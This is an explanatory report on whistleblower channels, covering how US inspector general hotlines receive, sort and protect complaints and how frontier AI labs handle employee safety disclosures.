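# Confidential Hotlines and Employee Disclosure Channels at Inspectors General and AI Labs

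## What disclosure channels are for

A disclosure channel lets people inside an organization report wrongdoing or danger without going through their own managers. In the United States federal government, the main disclosure channels are the hotlines of the inspectors general. An inspector general (IG) is an official who audits and investigates a government agency from inside it and reports to both the head of the agency and Congress. The hotline is the phone line, web form and staff that take in reports. A person who files a report is called a complainant.

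Private companies, now including the frontier AI labs, run similar channels. These labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Public interest in how they treat employees who speak up grew after May 2024, when news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it.

### Why bad news needs a second route

An employee who finds a problem normally tells a supervisor, who fixes it or passes it up. This fails when the supervisor caused the problem or stands to lose if others learn of it. The Senate committee that considered the bill creating most inspectors general called it "a fact of life" that managers do not always come forward with the failings of their own programs. *The Inspectors General* (Kopff, 1980), an article for the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, gives the committee's reasons. Evidence of waste or wrongdoing may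 reflect on the agency head personally, and it may weaken support in Congress for the agency's other programs.

Employees are also likely to know about wrongdoing first. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025), Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI point out that staff at AI companies often witness wrongdoing well before the public or the government hears of it, but may keep quiet for fear of retaliation (adverse treatment for making a report). The people who helped build a new AI model may be the only ones with the knowledge to recognize its risks.

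Older industries show what can happen when such knowledge stays inside. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, recounts how tobacco companies confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modeled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company kept describing climate projections as speculative. In both cases the leadership already knew the findings, so an employee who took them to a manager would have told the company nothing new. The people who needed to hear them were outside the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends remedies broader than employee reporting. Companies should have to share their risk findings, and independent experts should check them. A disclosure channel is most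 useful where those duties do not exist or where a company meets them dishonestly.

Third-party compliance reviews are outside checks on whether a company follows its own safety rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that AI company employees may censor themselves in front of the reviewers, especially if everyone on staff gains when a model ships or the company's valuation rises. Employees may also worry that speaking to a reviewer would breach a confidentiality agreement. The paper suggests remedies including anonymous reporting systems, private interviews and a clear explanation from management of what the agreements do and do not forbid.

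### Where inspectors general came from

The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) traces the office to the late 1950s, when Congress gave the State Department an "IG and Comptroller". Most accounts give more weight to events at the Department of Agriculture in 1962 involving Billie Sol Estes, a Texas businessman.

Estes ran a large grain storage operation under an Agriculture program. As Kopff tells it, his financial statements showed his net worth rising from $6 million to $13 million in about six months. A suspicious official in Dallas sent them to the Internal Revenue Service, where staff found that Estes's tax returns showed losses of millions of dollars. The tax officials took no action and did not alert Agriculture. Other agencies also had some of the evidence, but nobody put it together. The government acted only in 1962, after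 the editor of a weekly newspaper in Pecos, Texas, reported that Estes had borrowed millions against fertilizer tanks that did not exist.

Agriculture Secretary Orville Freeman responded by placing the department's auditors and investigators under one official who reported directly to him. A later secretary, Earl Butz, abolished the arrangement in 1974. The office had existed only at the secretary's discretion, and Congress began to establish inspectors general by law.

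The push for statutory inspectors general started in 1976 with the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which had more than 129,000 employees and a central investigative unit of ten people with a ten-year backlog. Hearings in 1977 found similar weaknesses across the government. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Statutory Offices of Inspector General (Leadership and Resources)* (1981), some auditors answered to the officials whose programs they audited, and some investigators had orders to drop inquiries already under way. Every department and agency that the proposed Inspector General Act would cover opposed it at first. The House passed it 388 to 6, and President Carter signed it on October 12, 1978. The Act covered twelve departments and agencies.

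According to the Congressional Research Service, 70 federal inspectors general now hold offices established by statute. The president appoints 33 of them, with the Senate's consent, at the Cabinet departments and larger agencies. Agency heads appoint 30 more at smaller bodies. The other seven work under separate laws.

Under the 1978 Act, an agency head has general supervision over the inspector general but may not stop an audit or investigation. The agency head also may not alter the inspector general's regular report to Congress, but can attach comments. One exception is that the Secretary of Defense can block inquiries that need access to certain material, such as operational plans or intelligence, and must then explain the decision to congressional committees.

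The Act gave weaker protection to the person holding the office. President Reagan removed every incumbent on his first day in 1981, and the House Committee on Government Operations found that nobody had meaningfully reviewed their performance first. All sixteen posts were vacant for at least four months. Congress has since tightened the rules on removal, most recently in 2022.

### What federal employees may report

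The provision on employee complaints is now section 407 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. An inspector general may receive and investigate information from an agency's employees about:

- a violation of law, rules or regulations, such as a faked invoice
- mismanagement, such as a program that has lost track of its equipment
- gross waste of funds, such as paying for a building that nobody will use
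- abuse of authority, such as a manager who steers work to a relative
- a "substantial and specific danger" to public health and safety, such as a failing dam that the agency has decided not to inspect.

The examples do not come from the statute. The word "may" allows the inspector general to decline a case. In the same section, Congress limited the disclosure of complainants' identities and banned reprisals by managers. The ban on reprisals does not protect an employee who knew the complaint was false or willfully disregarded whether it was true.

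The last item on the list lets an employee report a danger without naming a broken rule. This matters a good deal for AI, as explained below.

### Open, confidential and anonymous reports

Complainants can choose how much to reveal about themselves. Suppose a payments clerk at a federal agency notices her supervisor approving invoices for work nobody did.

An employee makes an **open report** if she writes to the inspector general under her own name and lets the office share her name with anyone who needs it to handle the case. She makes a **confidential report** if she gives hotline staff her name and they promise not to tell others. She makes an **anonymous report** if she mails in copies of invoices with no name or return address, so that even the recipient does not know who sent them.

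When a clerk reports anonymously, investigators cannot ask her which invoices to look at next or tell her what they did. If her supervisor guesses that she made the report and demotes her, she will find it harder to show that the report was the reason. If she instead gives her name in confidence, investigators can keep talking to her, but the inquiry can stall if they cannot take the next step without exposing her.

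### Internal, regulatory and public disclosure

Reports also differ in where they go. **Internal disclosure** stays within the organization. Anthropic, for example, has a policy for employees who believe the company has broken its own safety rules (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, the company revised the policy to add more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

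**Regulatory disclosure** goes to a public authority. Someone who works on a model sold in Europe can use the European AI Office's online whistleblower tool. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference guide for lab staff, lists this tool.

**Public disclosure** makes a concern known to everyone. For example, on June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk. Six of the signatories withheld their names.

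The signatories accepted that employees should first use an anonymous process that leads to the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, provided that the process is adequate. Until such a process exists, they argued, employees should remain free to go to the public. This order is reasonable because a public disclosure can irreversibly release trade secrets or dangerous technical details. It also means that a company with a poor internal channel has a weaker case for demanding silence.

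An inspector general has features of both internal and external channels. The office is inside the agency, so a federal employee who calls the hotline has not gone to an outsider. But the inspector general also answers to Congress, unlike a company's compliance department.

### Frontier AI labs and their safety frameworks

There is no agreed list of frontier AI labs. California law covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Another way to identify these labs is to look at which companies have published a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. METR, a research organization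 that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September.

Most of the frameworks follow the same steps. The company names a capability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold for that capability and tests its models against it, usually before release and often during training. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards, which may include tighter security for its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and limits on what users can do with it. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back. METR found commitments to halt deployment in nine of the twelve policies and to halt development in eight.

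OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Outsiders learned of the result because the company chose to publish it. Otherwise, they would have depended on someone who had seen the tests to disclose them.

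Some AI safety frameworks provide for employee disclosure. Microsoft's allows employees to raise concerns about the framework through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they choose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework 75% for speak-up culture based on that passage, which shows what Microsoft promises but not how the channels perform.

### Safety concerns that involve no breach of law

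Most hotline complaints allege that someone broke a rule, so the investigator can compare the facts with a contract, a regulation or a budget. For a safety concern at an AI lab, there may be no such standard. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made this its main objection to existing whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks it raised were not yet regulated.

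Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company that trains a model that beats its competitors. A routine safety test shows that users could, with a little effort, get the model to plan and carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In a hurry, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around, misstates the test results in public, and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold thought this conduct was not clearly illegal, though a prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster. Writing in mid-2025, they doubted that an employee fired for reporting the results to a government agency would have any legal recourse.

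Breaking a safety framework was not in itself unlawful either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a "voluntary framework", and the company presents some of its safety goals as public targets rather than firm commitments. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk to be minimal. These lapses broke no law, but they are the kind an employee might notice.

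California has since narrowed the gap with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Kodama and Chen note that false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk can also violate the law, so an employee in the hypothetical might now be able to report the misstated test results as a breach of law.

The gap has not closed, however. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets its legal obligations, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also addresses some legal requirements in separate documents. An employee who sees their company ignore a voluntary practice may therefore have trouble telling whether it has broken the law.

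Some concerns are about a company's judgment rather than a broken promise. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two competent employees could disagree about the same evidence, and the one who thought the company was wrong would have a different estimate of the danger but no violation to report.

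The federal list of reportable wrongdoing could in principle cover this employee, because a "substantial and specific danger" need not be illegal. The difficulty is the word "specific". Bullock and Arnold expect that similar wording in a proposed federal law for AI employees would probably exclude fears about highly speculative future harms, but any warning about a model the company has not yet released is to some degree a prediction.

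## How an inspector general hotline receives and sorts complaints

An inspector general's hotline receives many more complaints than the office can investigate, so much of its work is sorting them. The inspectors general produced a joint guide to hotline practice in 2010. Each office of inspector general (OIG) still has its own procedures, but the forms and instructions that offices publish have much in common.

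### Making contact

Complainants usually reach an inspector general's office through a web form, phone line or email address. The Defense Department's inspector general prefers the form. (The Trump administration has rebranded the department as the Department of War, so the office appears as both DoD OIG and DoW OIG.) DoD OIG's *Read Before Filing* asks complainants to write concisely, limit acronyms and attach only the most relevant documents.

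The ways people can contact a hotline greatly affect its workload. The Defense hotline stopped accepting free-form email and installed a phone system that connects callers directly to the agencies they most often want. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Inspector General Hotline gives DOD employees options*, the two changes cut the staff's contacts by two-thirds and allowed them to handle more cases. The drop is an improvement if the missing contacts were misdirected calls, but some may have been employees who found the complaint form too much trouble.

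### What the complainant has to supply

The form on the National Science Foundation OIG's *Hotline* page has separate sections for the complainant, the person accused, the complaint and any witnesses. On the Energy Department OIG's *Hotline* page, complainants write a narrative, add documents and list any other action they are taking. Listing other actions can keep two offices from unknowingly working on the same case. Neither office requires complainants to give their names.

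More detailed advice comes from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), the body through which federal inspectors general coordinate. Its Integrity Committee handles complaints about inspectors general themselves. CIGIE's *Guidance and FAQs* lists what a complaint to the committee should contain:

- the name, job title and agency of the person accused
- where the wrongdoing happened and on what dates
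- the specific acts, in chronological order, and how the complainant knows about them
- documents that directly support the allegations
- the names of other people with direct knowledge
- any other agencies that have received the complaint, and what they have done with it.

The same advice would help the payments clerk in the earlier example. A complaint that her supervisor is corrupt gives hotline staff nothing to look up, but if she writes that he approved three invoices between March and May for cleaning a building that was closed at the time, an investigator can compare the invoices with the building's records.

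Staff then open a case record. Congressional offices also receive such reports, and the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, which advises their staff on working with whistleblowers, has written a model procedure for them. Under it, congressional staff write down the person's employer, the issue, any earlier disclosures and what the person hopes to achieve. They acknowledge the report and say when they expect to follow up. They also enter the report in a secure tracking system and restrict access to colleagues who need to know.

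### Checking jurisdiction

Many complaints to inspector general hotlines belong elsewhere. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the Department of Health and Human Services runs one of the busiest hotlines in the government. Its *Before You Submit a Complaint* directs people with questions about Medicare coverage or a lost card to Medicare's website, and employees who allege discrimination to their agency's equal employment officer. The Defense hotline turns away disputes over pay, requests for military records and child support matters. In 2009, the Department of Veterans Affairs OIG's *Specific Reporting Requirements* advised people who disagreed with a law to contact their elected representative.

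The Integrity Committee applies two tests at this stage. The complaint must concern someone the committee has authority over, such as an inspector general or a designated senior staff member. It must also describe misconduct as the committee defines it, such as abuse of authority or gross waste of funds. The committee cannot act on a complaint that fails either test, even if it is well documented.

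### Screening for seriousness and evidence

Staff then decide how urgent the complaint is and whether it contains enough information to act on. The Defense hotline gives priority to contacts about imminent threats, threats of harm and threats to national security. Federal News Network (2015) reported that a lower-priority complaint to the Defense hotline could once wait several months before investigators looked at it. By March 2015, the office had cleared its backlog and was handling even "priority three" cases well within 30 days.

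When weighing the evidence, the Integrity Committee looks for disputed facts that raise substantial questions of wrongdoing. It may first ask the accused official to respond in writing within 20 days, and a convincing response can end the matter without an investigation. Asking for a response saves effort when there is an innocent explanation, but it also alerts the official before investigators have collected any evidence. CIGIE therefore warns accused officials not to look for the complainant, influence witnesses or block access to documents.

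A short deadline can also distort screening. On September 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army, Navy and Air Force to overhaul how their inspectors general handle complaints. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Orders IG Overhaul, Sparks Oversight Alarm* reports that the new rules require staff to assess the credibility of every complaint within seven days and dismiss complaints they judge not credible. Officials interviewed for Reuters' *'Assault on oversight'* (2025) knew of no previous timeline for evaluating complaints. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that Hegseth wanted staff to use AI in this first assessment.

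House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Pete Hegseth* objected that the memo did not specify who would carry out the assessment. Faith Williams of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, thought the assessment could be beneficial, but she disliked an instruction to identify and manage people who file repeated complaints without credible evidence. She told Nextgov, in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025), that the memo seemed to assume that complaints were false or malicious.

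A hotline can reject a complaint about a parking space within seven days, but it may not be able to obtain invoices from another office in that time. A complainant who already has the documents therefore has a better chance of having the complaint accepted than one who only knows where they are. A person who has filed two earlier complaints may also be right about a third.

### Where a complaint can go

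After screening, an office has five main options. With the clerk's complaint, it could:

- open an investigation, if the invoices suggest fraud
- start an audit, if the agency seems to be checking all its invoices badly
- refer the complaint to agency management and ask for a report, if the supervisor seems to have skipped a purchasing rule and little money is at stake
- refer it to another body, if a different agency paid the invoices
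- close it, if the clerk gave too little detail and staff cannot reach her.

Investigations have the most formal rules. CIGIE's *Quality Standards for Investigations* (2025) extends the inspectors general's common standards to investigations by staff outside an office's investigations division. State offices have their own rules, such as the Virginia Office of the State Inspector General's *Hotline Policies and Procedures Manual*, which has separate sections on assigning cases, gathering evidence, and planning and documenting interviews.

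When an inspector general's office refers a complaint to management, management does the fact-finding, but the office can still review the result. The Department of Commerce OIG's *Guide to Conducting Administrative Inquiries* (2021) explains the process to managers. The part of the department that receives the referral conducts an inquiry and submits a report, and the inspector general's staff then review whether the report is sufficient.

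Whichever route a complaint takes, the inspector general's office establishes facts and makes recommendations but cannot punish anyone. The agency decides how to respond. If investigators confirm the clerk's account, her agency's management will decide whether to discipline the supervisor.

### Volume at the Defense hotline

The DoW OIG runs one of the largest hotlines. Its staff received 22,341 contacts and referred 9,609 cases for action, either within the office or to the department, or about 43 cases for every 100 contacts (DoW OIG, 2026). The fact sheet with these figures does not state the period it covers or how long the cases took.

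| Type of allegation in referred cases | Share |
|---|---|
| Personal misconduct or ethical violations | 31% |
| Personnel matters | 22% |
| Whistleblower reprisal or restriction | 15% |
| Procurement or contract administration | 10% |
| Criminal allegations | 7% |
| Other | 16% |

More than half of the allegations concerned personal conduct or personnel matters. Contract problems, which people often associate with inspectors general, made up a tenth. Retaliation, which has its own procedures, was the third-largest named category.

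The share of complaints that become cases seems fairly stable. From October 2021 through March 2022, the hotline received more than 8,000 allegations and opened 3,485 cases, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon recovered millions from contractors using tip line, report shows* (2022). That is at most 44%, although allegations and contacts may not be quite the same.

Far fewer complaints end in a full inquiry by the inspector general's own staff. DoD OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists 16 administrative investigations completed between April and September 2025. These covered misconduct by senior officials, reprisal against whistleblowers, and restriction, which means preventing service members from communicating with Congress or an inspector general. DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists 15 more for the next six months. The office's criminal investigators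 work separately, and other parts of the department handle many of the remaining cases.

The Integrity Committee's figures are more extreme. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the committee received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025 and completed 15 investigations, or about one for every 1,100 complaints. Many of the complaints may have failed the committee's jurisdiction tests, so this ratio does not show that it ignored good ones. But GAO also found that the committee frequently missed requirements when investigating allegations, according to *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026).

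Hotlines are hard to compare because Congress does not require the necessary numbers. The Defense report reproduces the legal requirements for semiannual reports. These include counts of convictions, referrals for prosecution and investigative reports, but not the number of complaints received, the share that staff closed without action, or the time staff took.

### What the complainant hears

A complainant may hear very little. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that inspectors general do not have to update their sources, even when they investigate. Most federal employees can also take a disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that enforces whistleblower protections. If the Office of Special Counsel decides the disclosure warrants an investigation, it refers the matter to the employee's agency and requires that agency to report back. The agency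 may assign the investigation to its own inspector general.

The Integrity Committee tells complainants in advance that they may receive confirmation that the complaint arrived, a request for more information, notice of a referral and notice of the final outcome, but no other information on the status of a case. A complainant who has heard nothing about a referral or an outcome should assume the review is still going on. The law allows up to 217 days from receipt of an allegation to the final notices, including 150 for the investigation, and the committee must notify Congress if it takes longer.

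Hegseth's September 2025 memo went much further, calling for updates every 14 days. They would reassure many complainants, and Williams thought this part of the memo could help. But the updates also go to the subject of the complaint and the subject's commander. In a small unit, each update could give them another chance to work out who complained.

### Referring a complaint to the office it concerns

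Inspectors general refer complaints to management partly because they have too few investigators and partly because managers know their own programs. A manager can often correct a payroll error, for example, in an afternoon. The danger is that the complaint reaches the people it accuses or their friends.

The risk is greatest in the military. The GI Rights Hotline, which advises military personnel, warns that an inspector general may pass an investigation to lower ranks. The officer who conducts it may belong to the complainant's own command. Critics quoted by The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, also complain that the agencies under scrutiny oversee the system.

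Referral can be slow even when nobody has anything to hide. An older review by the HHS inspector general, *CMS's Processing of Complaints Received Through the 1-800-HHS-TIPS Hotline*, followed up on complaints that the hotline had sent to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. It found that CMS had resolved most of them, but that 12% remained unresolved at least a year after they arrived. The contractors that CMS uses to look into complaints took an average of 163 days to start work and in one case 660, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OIG tells CMS to improve hotline responses*. These delays suggest poor administration more than a cover-up, but a complainant waiting for an answer could not tell which was the cause. CMS agreed to improve its written guidelines.

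Referral can also lower the quality of investigations. The Defense hotline referred 3,600 allegations to other parts of the department in 1990 and 1991. GAO's *DOD Hotline Referrals* found that investigators generally followed procedures but had not written the required investigative plan in half of the cases reviewed. An advisory group reviewed allegations against senior officials and other sensitive matters, which gave the department some protection against the worst conflicts of interest.

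An office that refers complaints can limit the harm by setting a deadline, choosing a recipient outside the accused person's chain of command, and checking the report that comes back. Checking the report takes up some of the staff time that referral is meant to save.

### Contractors or in-house staff

Some offices have saved time on intake by paying an outside company to answer the phone. According to *Federal Inspectors Often Difficult to Reach, Group Says* (Orr, 2009), a 2009 POGO report on inspectors general found that offices often outsourced their hotlines to call centers, which made it harder for whistleblowers to report waste and fraud effectively. POGO recommended that contractors not staff hotline intake.

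The recommendation drew praise and objections, and POGO revised it in a letter to the chair of CIGIE, which was then reviewing hotline practice. POGO had learned that some offices received an overwhelming number of tips, many unrelated to their work, and that federal staff who processed them all had less time to investigate the good ones. It now accepted that an overburdened office could pay contractors to answer calls and transcribe tips, but said that only federal employees should decide which complaints to prioritize.

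POGO still preferred in-house intake. Whistleblowers who fear retaliation are often reluctant to speak openly, and POGO thought they could be even more reluctant with a contractor, especially one who did not know the agency. If an office did hire a contractor, the call takers should know enough about the agency to recognize its programs by their acronyms.

The compromise depends on this condition because the federal employee who ranks the complaints works from the contractor's notes. If the call taker mishears the name of a program or leaves out a detail that seemed trivial, a serious complaint may be given low priority. An office could check for such errors by having its own staff listen to a sample of calls.

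### The 2025 dismissals

In January 2025, during his first week back in office, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including those at Defense and Veterans Affairs. By June 2026 the total was nearly 20, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a research institute, found that most of the posts had stayed vacant for more than eight months.

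The hotlines stayed open after the dismissals because career staff answer the calls and an acting inspector general can run the office. At the Defense Department, acting inspector general Steven Stebbins signed the report covering April through September 2025, and a new inspector general, Platte Moring, was in place by the next report. The office completed almost the same number of administrative investigations in the two reporting periods.

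These totals cannot show whether an office has become more cautious about complaints that would embarrass the administration. An acting inspector general who expects to lose the job may hesitate to open such a case. In November 2025, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities cited reports that the administration had removed the acting inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency for trying to give information to Congress and prosecutors. By August 2026, *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz, 2026) had described canceled reports and deleted web pages at inspector general offices. Employees who read such news may decide not to call the hotline.

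### The funding cutoff

The second setback directly affected the hotlines. In late September 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told CIGIE that it would withhold the council's funding for the new fiscal year. CIGIE runs Oversight.gov, which publishes more than 34,000 inspector general reports and hosts the websites of 28 individual offices. Federal law requires each office to have a site with a link for reporting waste, fraud and abuse. According to Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds*, the council's acting chair, Tammy Hull, told lawmakers that money was available in an account with no expiry date. A spokesman for the budget office told CBS News that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan" and that the public would no longer pay for it.

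Inspector general websites began going offline on October 1, when their funding ran out. According to Roll Call's *Inspector general websites disappear as government shuts down* (2025), visitors to at least half a dozen found only a notice citing "a lack of apportionment of funds". Government Executive (2025) counted at least 15 of the 28 sites offline, while the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities put the number at more than two dozen. Bogardus's *Watchdog websites go dark as White House cuts funds* (2025) reported that the public could not file whistleblower complaints at many agencies.

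Some offices found partial substitutes. The inspector general for the Architect of the Capitol, who maintains the buildings of Congress, put up a page with only hotline information, according to Defense One (2025). A new House Judiciary website listed hotline contacts for more than 20 offices. By mid-October, at least four offices were still completely offline. Employees could try calling those offices' hotlines if they already had the numbers, but they could not find the numbers on the offices' own sites.

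Nobody knows how many complaints the outage prevented. POGO's *The Administration's Latest Attack on Oversight* notes that there is no count of disclosures made through these sites, but that the VA hotline, whose website was on the platform, receives 30,000 to 40,000 contacts a year by all routes, or roughly 80 to 110 a day. Some people who could not get through in October may have tried again later, but others may have lost their nerve or missed the chance to report while the evidence was still available.

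Oversight.gov was publishing reports again by January 2026, and the National Science Foundation and Energy Department hotline forms run on its platform. In July 2026, House Republicans introduced a bill to abolish the council, which runs the site, and the bill's supporters cited GAO's findings about the Integrity Committee. In September, a panel of the council's former leaders proposed changes. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) presented the reforms as a way to preserve the watchdogs' independence. If Congress abolishes the council, the offices that rely on the platform will need another host for their hotline forms.

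## How a complainant's identity is protected and how it gets out

An employee who contacts an inspector general's hotline must decide whether to give their name. Federal law limits what the inspector general may do with that name, but the limit has an exception and does not bind other people who learn or guess the name.

### The federal rule

Under section 407(b) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, an inspector general who receives a complaint from an employee may not reveal the employee's identity without the employee's consent, unless the inspector general finds that disclosure is "unavoidable during the course of the investigation". The duty begins when the complaint arrives and has no end date.

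The inspector general decides whether disclosing an employee's identity is unavoidable. Section 407 does not require a judge's approval or a warning to the employee, and it sets no penalty for a wrong decision. According to *Inspectors General*, a guide from the public employee advocacy group PEER, a court may be unable to review the decision, and the employee may have no remedy even after showing an abuse of discretion. The Privacy Act, which governs federal records about individuals, allows some lawsuits over improper releases, but an employee can win damages only if the agency acted intentionally or willfully.

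In 2016, the DoD Hotline told complainants that its director could disclose a name if this was unavoidable in dealing with the complaint, for example because of a specific danger to health or safety. If a mechanic reports that a crew is about to fly with a cracked part, and only he knows which aircraft has it, the squadron may need to speak to him within the hour. The hotline also warned that disclosure might be necessary during "corrective action", which usually comes after the investigation that section 407(b) mentions.

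Investigators cannot pursue some complaints without revealing the complainant's name. If an employee alleges that her supervisor blocked her promotion because she reported him, investigators have to ask about her promotion.

The section covers complaints from "an employee", so on its face it leaves out a contractor's engineer, a retired official or a member of the public. Other provisions protect some of the people it omits. One treats members of the armed forces as Defense Department employees for this purpose. Another requires inspectors general to put a reporting link on their websites. It gives the same protection to anyone who uses the link to report fraud, waste or abuse, and bars the office from requiring a name. The contractor's engineer may therefore have a stronger legal claim to confidentiality if he uses the link than if he phones.

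Section 407(b) also binds only the inspector general, so a coworker, a member of Congress or a journalist can name the complainant without violating it. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own inspectors general, whose offices the 1978 Act did not create. Their promises of confidentiality rest mainly on military regulations.

### The Justice Department's version

A Justice Department regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) bars the department's inspector general from disclosing an employee's identity "during the pendency of an investigation", with the same exception for unavoidable disclosures.

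The regulation alone does not cover complaints that never lead to an investigation or complaints whose investigation has closed. Both gaps could matter. For example, a supervisor may decide on a promotion, or a journalist may request the case file, years after an investigation ends. But section 407(b) also applies to the Justice Department, and a regulation cannot take away protection that Congress has given by statute. Justice Department employees can therefore rely on the statute's longer protection, although those who have read only the regulation may not know it exists.

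### What each level of consent costs

Complainants choose at the start between an open, a confidential and an anonymous report.

With an open report, investigators can discuss the complainant's account directly with witnesses and managers, but the person accused may learn the complainant's name early.

More people may know a confidential complainant's name than the complainant expects. At the Department of Defense (DoD) Hotline in 2016, these people included the investigator assigned to the case, who might work outside the hotline. The hotline also said it could not guarantee confidentiality.

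Confidentiality can also block part of an investigation. Suppose the payments clerk from the earlier example tells investigators that, when they were alone, her supervisor told her to stop asking about the cleaning invoices. Investigators cannot ask him about the conversation without revealing that she reported it. They can ask for her consent to reveal her identity, and if she refuses, they can investigate the invoices without raising the conversation.

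Anonymity makes retaliation harder to prove, and it makes an investigation depend mostly on what the complainant writes the first time. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Office of the Inspector General Hotline Form* warns that an anonymous complaint may not be investigated thoroughly, or at all, if investigators need more information and have nobody to ask. A complainant can reduce this risk by opening an anonymous email account and checking it for questions, and some AI labs use reporting software for the same purpose.

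Anonymous complaints can lead to serious inquiries. In May 2024, the Defense Department's inspector general received three anonymous complaints within five days and opened an investigation of Major General Antonio Aguto on June 6. Aguto had commanded the Army group that coordinated security assistance to Ukraine. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Administrative Investigations* page lists the resulting report under March 2026. Because the complaints were anonymous, one person may have written all three, which would make them less persuasive than complaints from three different people.

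### Records requests and court cases

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can withhold details that would invade someone's privacy, and it can withhold law enforcement records that could reveal a confidential source. In *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), the Supreme Court refused to presume that everyone who gives the FBI information in a criminal investigation is a confidential source. Complainants are therefore safer with an express promise of confidentiality, preferably in writing.

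The person accused can also ask for records about themselves under the Privacy Act. Agencies can often withhold material that would identify a source they promised confidentiality. But the same act lets an agency release records without consent in some situations, such as to a congressional committee or under a court order. The DoD OIG hotline page refers complainants to these exceptions and to a longer list in the Federal Register. Section 407(b) still limits what the office can reveal about an employee's identity, but the office may share the rest of the complaint more widely.

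Courts can override a promise of confidentiality. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General (2021), which oversees the city government, tells complainants it will share their names only with organizations that need them or when a court or other legal authority orders disclosure.

In criminal cases, the government can normally keep an informer's identity secret. The Supreme Court held in *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) that this privilege gives way when the identity is relevant and helpful to the defense, or essential to a fair decision. Prosecutors may then have to choose between revealing the informer and dropping the charge. They will probably need the clerk as a witness if she is the only person who saw her supervisor take a bribe, but she may never have to appear if the invoices and bank records prove the fraud.

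### Referral letters

When an inspector general's office refers a complaint to management, the people who receive it can read what the complainant wrote. Deleting her name does little to protect her if the letter still contains the sentence "I processed the second invoice myself." Attachments can also expose her, since a printed invoice may carry the username of the person who printed it.

An office can avoid much of the risk of identifying a complainant by summarizing the allegation in its own words, keeping the original to itself, and requesting more records than it needs. A supervisor asked for only the three suspicious invoices will wonder who had seen them, but he learns much less if investigators request every cleaning invoice from the past year. These steps take more staff time, and a manager who must investigate from a vague summary may miss the point of the complaint.

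### Working out who wrote a report

Suppose the clerk's agency has 1,500 staff. She sends an anonymous report, and her supervisor manages to get a copy.

| What the supervisor learns from the report | Staff who fit |
|---|---|
| The author works at the agency | 1,500 |
| The author knows how the payments office approves invoices | 40 |
| The author has seen three invoices from a restricted folder | 6 |
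| The author was in the office when he approved the last one, on May 14 | 2 |

The first detail about the author's work divides the pool by almost 38, the second by about 7, and the third, the date, by 3. The date is dangerous because the supervisor already has the list of six. If a third of the agency's staff were in the office on May 14, the date alone would leave 500 possible authors, so a complainant who checks each detail in her draft separately can easily miss the danger.

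With two names left, the supervisor may remember which clerk once asked him why a closed building needed cleaning. Or he may guess wrong and punish the clerk who reported nothing.

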